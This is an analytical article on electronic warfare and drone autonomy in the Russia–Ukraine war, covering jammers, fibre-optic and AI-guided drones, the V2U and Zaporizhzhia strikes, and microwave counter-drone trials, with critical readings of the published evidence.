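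Russia announced mass production in late August, after all three known losses. It may consider the losses acceptable, or it may have nothing better. In Militarnyi's *Russia Deploys New Volna Kupol Garant EW Systems to Jam Starlink*, Beskrestnov argues that Russia has no other means of stopping the drones that are destroying its supply trucks in the south.

Smaller jammers have also been destroyed. In *“Black Eye” Closed*, Litnarovych and Frolova describe how a platoon of the Freedom of Russia Legion, a unit of Russians fighting for Ukraine, searched for and destroyed a jammer that had been blocking Mavic and FPV drones on their two usual bands. In these cases, only the search was electronic warfare. Destroying the jammers required explosives and a drone that could get through the jamming.

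Ukraine has begun to make drones specifically to attack jammers. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), Skyfall upgraded its Vampire, a six-rotor night bomber, to fly through jamming and attack the jammers, which had been shielding Russian air defences from Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's General Staff counted 81 Russian air-defence systems destroyed between 1 March and late May 2026. Destroying jammers plausibly helped, since a drone that can reach one launcher can often reach the next, but the count doesn't show how many of the 81 had lost a jammer first.

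### Jammers on drones

A drone can carry a jammer close to its target without risking a crew, and high enough to clear hills and trees. But the jammer adds weight and cost and drains the battery, and on a one-way attack drone it is lost on every flight.

Russia tried defensive jamming on Shaheds in 2026 to stop interceptor drones, which can cost as little as $2,000 each. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026) reports that Russia had already tried rear-view cameras and air-to-air missiles. In mid-May, Beskrestnov suspected that some Shaheds carried two kinds of jammer, one against interceptors and one against radars, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's official reveals how Russia learned to jam interceptor drones* (2026). Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, confirmed the jammers against interceptors later that month and said they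 were at the rear of the drone.

These jammers target the interceptor's video. Beskrestnov explained in August in Geekweek's *Rosjanie użyli "zagłuszarek" na dronach. Ukraiński ekspert bije na alarm* (2026) that their signal reaches the pilot's ground receiver stronger than the interceptor's video signal, so the pilot sees nothing.

The Shahed's jamming becomes more effective as the interceptor closes in, so the pilot loses the picture just before impact, when the pilot needs it most. Suppose the Shahed carries a 10-watt jammer and is 10 km from the pilot, while the interceptor sends its video at 1 watt from 2 km away. The jammer has ten times the power but is five times as far away, so its signal at the receiver is only 0.4 times as strong as the video. When the interceptor catches up, both signals come from the same distance and the jammer's is ten times as strong. A directional antenna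 can't help at that point, because the interceptor and the Shahed are in the same direction.

Shaheds carrying jammers would be a good weapon in theory, but Bendett called the early results mixed in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Upgrades Shahed Drones With EW Systems to Jam Ukrainian Defenses* (2026). He said that most attempts had involved light reconnaissance drones and that Russia had probably fitted too few jammers to make much difference. The same article reports that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptors had doubled in four months. In July, Sereda cited Beskrestnov's figure in *Ukrainian forces are shooting down 92–96 per cent of conventional 'Shahed' drones*, which applies to propeller-driven Shaheds deep behind Ukrainian lines, and said that Russia was turning to jets in response.

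These figures suggest that the jammers hadn't changed the overall outcome by July. Showing whether a Shahed with a jammer survived more often than one without would require separate counts. Reports from soldiers became more frequent in August, and Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Geran Kamikaze Drones with EW Systems to Counter Interceptors* (2026) included a photograph of the jammer's antennas on a Geran. Beskrestnov concluded that the method worked and that Ukraine should put jammers on its own long-range drones. He recommended that interceptor crews change frequencies regularly, because Russia was finding the current ones in information that manufacturers had published.

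On 16 July 2026, the American defence company L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test with Shield AI, which makes software for autonomous aircraft. Several drones carried a small electronic warfare payload that detected and characterised previously unknown radio threats, and they shared the data through L3Harris's spectrum management network. Shield AI's software, on board an L3Harris drone called Green Wolf, then sent the drones behind it around the danger, and no human took part in the decision. The two companies had tested the combination in simulation in February.

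Green Wolf carried equipment for electronic attack, but L3Harris doesn't report that it jammed anything. The company also gives no figures for how many transmitters the drones found, how accurately they located them or how long the rerouting took. On the published evidence, the trial showed that drones can find and avoid a threat, which is useful to an attacker, but not that they can disable it. The drones chose routes rather than targets, so the test didn't take a human out of the loop in the Pentagon's sense. But another drone could use the same location data to strike the threat, and somebody would then have to decide whether a person has to approve the target.

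### Does the side that jams first win?

A toy model, with all its numbers invented, can test whether the side that jams first wins, as these cases might suggest.

Suppose sides A and B have 100 drones each. In one simultaneous exchange, each working drone disables 0.3 enemy drones. Without jamming, each side loses 30 and ends with 70. If A jams first, it disables half of B's drones before the exchange. B's remaining 50 drones then disable 15 of A's, so A ends with 85. A's 100 drones disable 30 of B's 50, so B ends with 20.

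This lopsided result depends on A being able to jam every type of drone that B flies. If 80 of B's drones don't use a radio link, A can jam only half of the other 20, so B starts the exchange with 90 working drones. A ends with 73 and B with 60. Jamming first still helps A, but compared with not jamming at all, A ends with only 3 more drones and B with 10 fewer.

Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. The table applies both shares to side B.

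| Case | A's working drones at the start | B's working drones at the start | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody jams | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| A jams first, all of B's drones use radio | 100 | 50 | 85 | 20 |
| A jams first, 20 of B's drones are immune | 100 | 60 | 82 | 30 |
| A jams first, 70 are immune | 100 | 85 | 74.5 | 55 |
| A jams first, 80 are immune | 100 | 90 | 73 | 60 |
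| Both jam before the exchange, all drones use radio | 50 | 50 | 35 | 35 |

The last row shows that going first doesn't itself produce the advantage. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of working drones at the start, A ends with *a* − 0.3*b* and B with *b* − 0.3*a*. A's lead is therefore 1.3 × (*a* − *b*), which doesn't include timing. Timing matters only because the side that jams first may catch the other before it can jam back.

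A also loses its lead if its jamming affects its own drones as much as B's. If 80 of B's drones are immune and A mistakenly jams 10 of its own, both sides start with 90 drones and end with 63. If none of B's drones are immune, A could jam up to 49 of its own and still come out ahead.

The model also treats a jammed drone as lost for good. If B's 50 jammed drones land safely and fly again the next day, B ends with 70 instead of 20, and A's lead falls from 65 drones to 15. In that case, the 65-drone lead helps A only if A can use it that day, for example to take a village.

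The model is much simpler than real fighting, which involves more than one exchange and in which most drones attack people and vehicles rather than other drones. Its least realistic assumption is that jamming has no drawbacks for A.

### What going first costs

The most immediate drawback of offensive jamming is that it can jam the attacker's own side. Both armies use similar radios in the same bands, and the jammer has to cover the area where the attacker's drones are about to strike. A truck's jammer can also interfere with a friendly drone passing overhead, but usually only for a moment. To avoid jamming its own drones, an attacker can reserve a frequency, ground them for an agreed period, or attack with fibre-optic drones while the jammers run, as the Russians did near Pokrovsk.

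Identifying a drone before jamming it also helps. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Electronic Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes Ukrainian systems that intercept a drone's video and check within seconds whether the drone is Russian or Ukrainian. Previously, one operator found the drone and passed the details to another, who jammed it, which took minutes. StrategyPage gives no error rate, and the method depends on readable video, which is getting harder to obtain. *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine's analogue detectors will be unable to pick up the Molniya's video once the switch is complete.

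Jamming also reveals the jammer's position, which can quickly lead to its destruction. Of the ten Volna systems that Ukraine had identified by July, three were known to have been lost by August. The risk depends on how long a jammer transmits as well as how powerfully. One that runs for twenty minutes during an assault and then drives away is harder to hit than one that protects a depot all day. This favors the attacker, provided its jammer can move, but a sudden burst of jamming also warns the defenders that something is about to happen.

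Finally, the enemy learns from jamming which links to change. A pilot who loses the picture at the same place every day soon knows which band is unsafe there. In late 2025, *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (Haladei, 2025) reported that Russia no longer relied on one type of Chinese modem between 1,300 and 1,500 MHz and had begun using others in different bands. The Kyiv dome then pushed Russia to look for alternatives to these modems too. Jamming didn't cause every such change, since digital video and picture-based navigation have other advantages, but it makes the changes more urgent.

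A new jamming method therefore works best the first time. An attacker who has found an unprotected link can save the method for an important operation, since using it on a minor raid may waste it. A city's defenders can't hold a method back in this way, because they have to jam every night that drones come, which gives the enemy repeated chances to learn from it.

### When each pays

Attacking is most worthwhile against targets that are scarce, easy to locate and important to many enemy flights. The Volna jammer meets all three conditions. Even if destroying one took fifty $10,000 drones, they would cost a third of the jammer's price, and its loss would help every Starlink drone in the area.

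Jamming before an assault is worthwhile under narrower conditions than defensive jamming. The enemy has to depend on links that the attacker can jam, the attacker's own drones have to keep working, and troops or drones have to be ready to exploit the disruption before the enemy changes frequency. Russian units near Pokrovsk seem to have managed this in 2025. It would be harder against a force that flies 70% of its drones on fibre-optic cable. A commander who jams first without a follow-up mostly reveals the jammer's position and method to the enemy.

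Defensive jamming is useful wherever the enemy chooses when to attack and the target can't move out of the way. A vehicle jammer is worth carrying even if it stops only some of the drones, because the truck and its crew are worth much more than the jammer. Area defence is harder to justify on cost alone, but it can make sense for a capital city if there are also interceptors and missiles to stop the drones that keep flying.

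Against long-range drones, defence is often the only kind of electronic warfare available. The operator of a radio-controlled Shahed may be far inside Russia, beyond the reach of direction finders at the front, and a Shahed that guides itself has no operator to find once it is in the air.

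## Drones built to fly through jamming

A drone can get past a jammer by not using radio or by relying less on its pilot. Both armies in Ukraine use four methods, often in combination. The table orders them by how much of the pilot's work they take over, based on the four tasks of a drone strike.

| Method | Flying | Navigating | Choosing the target | Deciding to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic control | Pilot, helped by the autopilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
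| Navigation by camera and stored maps | Software | Software | A person, usually before launch | A person, usually before launch |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot, then software for the last stretch | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, when marking the target |
| Drones that search for targets | Software | Software | Software, within limits set before launch | Software, once a crew has launched the drone |

### Control through an optical fibre

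A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre, about as thin as fishing line, that unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel along the fibre as light, so radio jamming can't disrupt them. The picture also stays clear when the drone drops behind a hill or a tree line, where a radio signal would fade.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) points out that armies have steered missiles by wire for decades, and fibre-optic drones use the same idea. Russian fibre-optic drones became a serious problem for Ukraine in mid-2024, and a year later Ukraine was still trying to catch up with Russian production. According to the institute, both sides first worked on drones that could lock onto a target through their cameras, then turned to mass-producing fibre-optic drones when that technology proved slow to mature.

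The main new response to jamming in 2024 and 2025 was the fibre-optic cable, which gave pilots a better link instead of replacing them. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone chooses the target, watches it until impact and can still turn the drone away in the last second if a civilian appears. Many pilots of radio-controlled drones have less control because their video breaks up as the drone descends. Jamming therefore doesn't by itself force an army to build autonomous weapons. Ukraine's National Guard has responded to it mostly by keeping pilots in control, and fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those it uses.

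Fibre has drawbacks, though, which explain much of the interest in the other three methods. The drone can fly no farther than its fibre reaches, and every detour uses some up. Spools of 10 to 20 km are common, and longer ones exist. A fibre of the usual thickness weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 km weighs about 1.4 kg, not counting the spool and its casing. The drone has to carry all of it from take-off, because a fibre pulled across the ground from the crew's position would soon catch and break. If the drone can lift 3 kg, nearly half of its load is fibre. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, also finds that long cables add weight, reduce the payload and shorten the flight.

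Snagging is harder to quantify. The fibre settles over whatever the drone has flown past, so it can catch on branches or power lines, and a passing vehicle can cut it. Pilots have to avoid tight turns and doubling back. When the fibre breaks, the pilot loses control of the drone and its video feed at the same time.

Fibre is also no use to a drone that has to fly hundreds of kilometres, and each fibre-guided drone needs its own pilot, which is a problem for an army short of people.

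### Navigation by camera and map

A drone that has lost satellite navigation can find its position by comparing its camera's view with pictures of the ground stored before launch. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), an investigation that the Ukrainian technology site AIN published with the Molfar Intelligence Institute in November 2026. The equipment has since become cheap, small and easy to move from one type of drone to another.

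The drone can also track its own movement by measuring how the ground shifts from one picture to the next. This needs no map, but small errors add up over a long flight, so the drone has to correct them now and then by matching its view to a stored picture. According to RUSI analysts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, a drone that flies low and level can also correct its position by measuring the rise and fall of the ground with a laser and comparing the profile with a stored map.

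None of these methods needs a signal from outside, so neither jamming nor spoofing affects them, but they need ground with recognisable features. The X10D, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Skydio, could at first navigate this way only below 30 metres, because its cameras saw too little detail from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Fog and darkness hide the ground, and open water or a snow-covered field offers little to match. Stored pictures also go out of date, especially in a town under shellfire.

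The same study describes a 2024 demonstration in Ukraine of Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft whose software can estimate its position without satellites. It first flew at a test range with seven powerful jammers running. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 km behind the front and flew it another 95 km, where it found a battery of Buk air-defence missiles. It sent back the coordinates, and Ukrainian rockets hit the battery. The account relies on the company, but it shows how limited the software's role can be. The aircraft still needed a working link to report what it had found, and people decided how to respond.

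Ukraine's long-range attack drones depend on such navigation to cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the Russian border. A planned route may contain more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he received a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. A person still flew most of the final approach, although Ukrainian officials wouldn't say how the operator kept in contact with a drone more than 1,000 km away. The order is usually reversed on an FPV, where the pilot flies most of the way and software may take over at the end.

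Navigation software guides the drone but doesn't choose its target. People usually pick that before launch, as with a basic Shahed. Unless somebody regains contact with the drone, nobody will notice if a target building has since filled with people.

### Terminal guidance and local jammers

Terminal guidance is meant for the last part of the flight, when a radio-controlled FPV is most exposed to jamming. According to CSIS's 2025 study, the portable jammers that Russia places around valuable equipment work within about 200 to 300 metres. Recognition software could lock onto a target from about 1 km away on average in combat, and from 2 km in the best conditions. The pilot can therefore mark the target while the drone is still outside the jammed area. At 60 km/h, the drone then covers the last 300 metres on its own in only 18 seconds.

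A jammer that breaks the link much earlier is still effective, because the drone never gets close enough for the pilot to see a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained in the summer of 2024 that Russia was jamming along the front line instead of beside its equipment, so drones lost contact soon after launch. Some guidance systems can hold a drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The attack then depends on the link returning and the target still being there.

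Both sides now fit terminal guidance to cheap drones. CSIS found it on every mass-produced version of the Molniya, which originally cost about $300. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, an older attack drone that costs around $50,000. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module for FPVs costs $50 to $100. But Ukraine started buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

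The Molniya's guidance follows an object by its contrast and movement. It doesn't recognise the object as a tank or a bus, so only the person who marks the target judges whether it is military. If the tracking slips, the drone may hit something that nobody chose. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This kind of guidance is also better at hitting a tank than at hitting its weak point.

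A pilot who marks a truck from 1 km away, with the drone flying at 60 km/h, makes the decision a minute before impact and can cancel the strike during that minute only if the link holds. If the link drops, the pilot can't call off the strike when the driver climbs out or a family car pulls up alongside.

It is often hard to tell from video whether software was guiding the drone. A Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. ZALA Aero, the manufacturer, has credited Lancets with hitting fast naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering.

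### How much terminal guidance helps

The most widely quoted hit rates come from CSIS's 2025 study. Ukrainian operators put the success rate for most missions by small, cheap FPVs at 10% to 15%, and said that highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%. In its summary, CSIS puts the usual rate at 10% to 20% and says "autonomous navigation" raises it to 70% or 80%. That term is misleading because the improvement CSIS describes comes largely from terminal guidance after a pilot has confirmed a target.

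| Kind of mission | Missions that succeed | Drones needed per success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPVs, flown by hand | 10–15% | 7 to 10 |
| FPVs flown by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| Drones with autonomous final guidance | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

The last column is 1 divided by the success rate. CSIS also reports that one or two guided drones can often do what would otherwise take eight or nine, but this is nearly the same claim and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

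The improvement depends heavily on who would otherwise be flying. Going from a 15% hit rate to 75% is a fivefold gain, but a pilot who already hits 40% of the time would see less than a doubling. CSIS says strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which is at the low end of what its own percentages imply. The Fourth Law, a manufacturer, has advertised an improvement of "up to four times" for its own product, which is a best case. It can't hold for a highly skilled pilot, since four times 30% is more than 100%.

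None of these figures comes from a controlled trial in which crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Soldiers and manufacturers may count different things. The 10% to 15% for ordinary missions presumably includes drones that lost contact on the way. If the 70% to 80% covers only flights in which a pilot got close enough to mark a target, much of the difference comes from leaving out earlier failures.

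A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years, however, told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on tactical drones at the front. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the manufacturer said that guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough, moving targets caused problems, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away. Another company, ZIR System, told CSIS that its product locks on from 1 km and can hit a vehicle moving at 64 km/h.

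The two companies were describing different products, and perhaps different conditions. Terminal guidance very likely helps an average pilot attack a large vehicle behind a local jammer. A success rate of 70% or 80% across the whole front in 2025 is hard to believe because a developer of the technology was calling it mediocre. The software has had more than a year to improve since then, so these rates are weak evidence of how well it works at the end of 2026.

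### Drones that choose their own targets

With the most autonomous method, a crew gives the drone an area and a description of what to attack. The drone flies there, searches with its camera and strikes something that matches. It never needs a link, so a jammer has nothing to break. People decide whether to launch it, where it may search and what counts as a target, but nobody sees the particular vehicle or person before the drone attacks.

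The earliest well-known claim that such a weapon was used in combat comes from a 2021 United Nations report on Libya. Its panel of experts wrote that forces loyal to the Tripoli government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" their opponents in 2020, using combat drones or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2". Some news reports presented this as the first time a machine had killed without a human making the decision.

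The panel's report described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data connection, but it didn't identify an attack in which one chose its own target, or anyone killed in such an attack. The report's phrase "remotely engaged" could just as well describe a drone with an operator.

In June 2026, New Scientist reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces had sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar and switched them to a "Terminator mode", in which the drones cut their link, searched for targets and killed soldiers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes it as a test of drones "set to destroy anything in a given area". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has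 not confirmed the test and officially has no such weapons in service.

The claim comes from only one man in the drone business. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, though officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the account is accurate, the drones may not have needed to be very good at telling targets from anything else. Commanders who let a drone destroy anything in an area have already decided that everything there is a target, so the software only has to find something to hit.

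### The V2U

There is much more evidence about Russia's V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence first noticed it at an event in Kazan in September 2024 and published a description in June 2025. At that point, Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) still treated its abilities as unconfirmed. The Institute for the Study of War described what appears to be the same drone that month. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six, and they could strike without an operator's authorisation.

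Kohanets, citing Ukrainian intelligence, writes that a pilot could also fly the early V2U manually through a Ukrainian mobile network. CSIS reports that the V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile modems, while those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. The later drones therefore had no control link to jam, but operators also couldn't recall them after launch.

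The date of the change affects how to interpret the V2U's best-known attack. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled the group and then attacked. CSIS treats this as drones selecting their own targets and even deciding as a group. But V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator may have seen the vehicles and ordered the attack.

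The later version of the V2U has no modem, so no operator could have intervened during the flight. It likely chose its own target, given the missing communications, a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, and behaviour that soldiers have watched from the ground. The missing modem alone wouldn't prove this, since a basic Shahed has no modem either and flies to coordinates. CSIS is less sure about swarming. Groups of six or seven V2Us seem to keep formation and regroup when one is shot down, perhaps by recognising marks painted on each other's wings, but CSIS says it is inferring this from images.

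Calibre Defence considers it very achievable for the V2U to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look so unlike anything else. But both armies do much of their driving near the front in civilian vehicles, which a drone would struggle to identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that Ukrainian officials believed AI had guided the drone, a Molniya with an Nvidia minicomputer on board.

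Investigators had examined its wreckage and that of other Molniyas that struck the city. One of their main reasons, according to Meduza (2026), was that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Some of the drones hadn't exploded, and their data was unencrypted. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the investigators could see pictures and maps the drones had made on the way and tell from the code that the software had been trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks.

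Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's study of Russian drones, told the newspaper that the Nvidia hardware was the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. The recovered data seems to be stronger evidence. As Nvidia replied, such computers have many uses, but software that looks for propane tanks has few uses in an attack drone other than finding targets. The evidence comes from one side in the war, but it is physical, and the newspaper photographed the drone and its computer.

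Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Whether a human was in the loop depends on what the target was. According to The Insider, operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, and the software picked a target only on the final stretch. A person selected the target if it was the gas station, but the software did if it was a propane tank. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the flight could count as semi-autonomous in the first case and autonomous in the second.

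The drone did not reach a tank. It failed to get around a building near the station, so the three people died because of a flying or navigation failure, regardless of what the software had recognised.

### How far autonomy had come by late 2026

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side was using AI-powered drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. It regarded the Russian swarm drones as tests. It also expected cheap piloted FPVs to remain necessary for at least some months, because the new drones cost more and took longer to adapt to changes at the front.

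In April 2026, CSIS wrote that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", referring to the V2U without a modem. But in July, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* said that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the drone itself, and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. Elsewhere, the same paper says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

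These statements look contradictory, and the July paper doesn't fully resolve them. Most of the difference seems to come from how autonomy is defined. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is much easier to meet. A crude drone that searches a stretch of road and dives on the first thing resembling a howitzer would meet it but fall well short of CSIS's standard.

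Ukraine has been moving in the same direction, though officially people still decide whether to strike. In May 2025, its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "mothership" drone, still in testing, that could carry two FPVs up to 300 km and find and strike targets by itself. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. They were already heading for a known position, so by this account the software chose the timing of the attack, but not the target. The Fourth Law hopes to go further, with pilots eventually only having to launch a drone and assign it a point on the map.

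The latest assessments still describe autonomous drones as a small part of the war. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that they did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that it was plausible that hundreds or thousands would operate at once within a few years. In November, AIN cited Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can find and choose their own targets. That would bring autonomous target selection to much faster and heavier weapons than the V2U. The "autonomous guidance" that Beskrestnov blamed for the hits on Kyiv on 2 December could mean that the drones chose their own targets, or only that they navigated by camera.

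Such claims may become harder to check. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a link leaves no operator's log or video feed, so investigators depend on what they recover from the wreckage. In Zaporizhzhia they were lucky, because several drones failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the data. Ukrainian companies already encrypt their drones' software to stop Russia from copying it, and Russia has an obvious reason to do the same.

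## Electronic weapons against drones that need no radio link

Jamming control links does not affect a drone that operates without one, but other kinds of electronic warfare can. Such a drone runs on electronics and may also use satellite navigation, exchange data with other drones, or depend on a camera and recognition software. A defender can in principle attack any of these, but most of the methods are weaker than ordinary jamming or exist only as prototypes.

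### What is left to attack

Satellite navigation is the easiest of these to disrupt, and the basic Shahed depends on it. But disrupting it doesn't stop a drone that can navigate by camera, and it does little against a fibre-optic FPV.

Drones that attack as a group may use radio to share positions or divide up targets. Jamming those links may not stop any individual drone, because each can carry on with its own instructions. Suppose ten drones attack ten trucks, and every drone hits what it aims at. If the drones can coordinate, they hit all ten. If they can't, and each picks a truck at random, some will probably choose the same one, and the expected number of trucks hit is 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5. Jamming then saves three or four trucks on average, but the rest are still lost. Some groups may not use radio at all. CSIS suspects that V2Us keep formation by recognising marks on each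 other's wings, which would leave no link to jam.

A camera is harder to do without. GAO's *Directed Energy Weapons* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, explains that a laser can temporarily blind a sensor with glare or permanently damage it. A drone that uses its camera both to navigate and to find targets would then have little to rely on but its motion sensors. But a laser usually deals with one target at a time, and fog and storms weaken the beam.

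Defenders can also leave the camera working and deceive the software behind it. Armies have long used dummy tanks and guns against aerial cameras, and a recognition program may be easier to fool than a pilot, who might notice that a howitzer has left no tracks. In laboratories, researchers have made such programs misidentify objects by adding printed patterns, but a pattern that fools one program may not fool another, and defenders seldom know which program a drone is running. Dummies and printed patterns aren't electronic weapons, but like spoofing, they leave the drone armed. If its software fails to recognise a truck, it may keep searching and target a bus instead.

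According to *Review of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference on UAV Sensor Modules and Experimental Study*, high-power interference can affect most electronic equipment even if the attacker has no specific information about it, but it is too crude to feed a sensor false data of the attacker's choosing. Because it does not require that information, it is attractive against unfamiliar autonomous drones.

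### How a microwave weapon differs from a jammer

A high-power microwave weapon disrupts or damages a drone's electronics with a strong burst of radio energy. Unlike a jammer, it doesn't have to match a receiver's frequency or drown out an operator's signal. The burst creates unwanted currents inside the drone that can overwhelm circuit boards, power systems or sensors, according to a GAO description quoted in Popular Science's *The Air Force used microwave energy to take down a drone swarm*. Hopping between frequencies or replacing the radio with a fibre doesn't prevent this. A stronger effect destroys components, while a mild one may only make the flight computer restart, which can still bring down a quadcopter.

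One burst can affect many drones because the beam is wide. *Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements* (Khalil, Wang and Choi, 2025) models a weapon with a 1.5-metre antenna that operates at the same frequency as a microwave oven. Its beam is about 5 degrees across, so at 1 km it covers a circle 84 metres wide. A drone at the edge of that circle receives half as much energy as one at the centre.

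The width of the microwave beam also spreads its energy thinly. As with a jammer, the energy reaching the drone falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the range takes four times the power. A jammer competes with the operator's signal, which may be weak after travelling several kilometres. A microwave weapon has to deliver enough energy to disrupt the drone's electronics however far away the operator is, so it needs far more power for the same reach.

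Shielding shortens the range further. If a weapon can disable an ordinary drone at 1 km, it can disable one that withstands ten times as much energy only within about 320 metres (1 km ÷ √10). Khalil and colleagues similarly find almost no effect on hardened drones beyond a few hundred metres.

Their exact probabilities are much less believable. For a fragile drone at 1 km, they calculate a better than 99% chance of success within about a tenth of a second, and for a hardened one about 20% after a full second. But the weapon they model transmits 200 kilowatts for half a millionth of a second, so each pulse contains 0.1 joules. They also set the hardened drone's threshold at 0.1 joules per pulse, so the drone would have to absorb the entire beam to reach it. They checked their equations against simulations that made the same assumptions, not against real drones. The model is a fair guide to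 how range and power trade off, but it can't predict how many drones a real weapon would stop.

GAO warns that wide-beam weapons affect everything in an area, friend or foe, which could include the defender's own interceptor drones and radios. It also says the weapons' long-term effects on people's health are uncertain.

### What the trials found

Most published results are for Leonidas, a microwave weapon made by the American company Epirus. The table lists the trials reported in the most detail.

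| Trial | Who ran it | Drones disabled | Missing from the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manorbier, Wales, reported April 2025 | British Army and defence ministry, with a Thales-led group of companies | More than 100 in all, including two swarms of eight in one engagement | Number flown, type of drone |
| Camp Atterbury, Indiana, August 2025 | Epirus | 61 of 61, including 49 with one pulse | Distances |
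| US government test site, December 2025 | Epirus | One fibre-optic drone | Distance, number of attempts |
| White Sands, New Mexico, June 2026 | US Defense Department | 12 of 12 | Distance, type of drone |

None of the accounts mentions whether the drones had shielding, and none describes a drone that chose its own targets.

The British figures come from *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, by DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement organisation, and the size of the two swarms comes from The Next Web's *UK unleashes drone-zapping microwave weapon amid defence tech drive* (2025). DE&S says the weapon has a range of up to 1 km and is effective against threats that electronic warfare can't jam, but doesn't report testing it on any such threats. Sergeant Mayers, the first British soldier to bring down drones with it, found it easy to use and thought it would be a great asset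 if its range and power were improved.

At Camp Atterbury, Epirus invited officials from the United States and nine allied countries. *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (Axios, 2025), the only news report from the scene, describes the final swarm as 49 quadcopters. Epirus (2025) lists four earlier scenarios. Leonidas disabled two groups of three drones coming from opposite directions, dropped a single drone into a safe zone chosen in advance, and disabled three drones at different distances at once. When two drones flew close together, it hit the one an audience member had chosen and left the other unaffected. This last test is the company's best answer to GAO's concern about friendly equipment, although Epirus doesn't give the distance between the two drones.

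Disabling 61 out of 61 drones is weaker evidence than it looks, because drones disabled by the same pulse aren't independent tests. According to Epirus, Leonidas made only seven separate engagements. A weapon that fails in one engagement out of ten would still have a nearly 50% chance of completing seven without a failure. The company also arranged the event to suit spectators and to fit the site's range restrictions.

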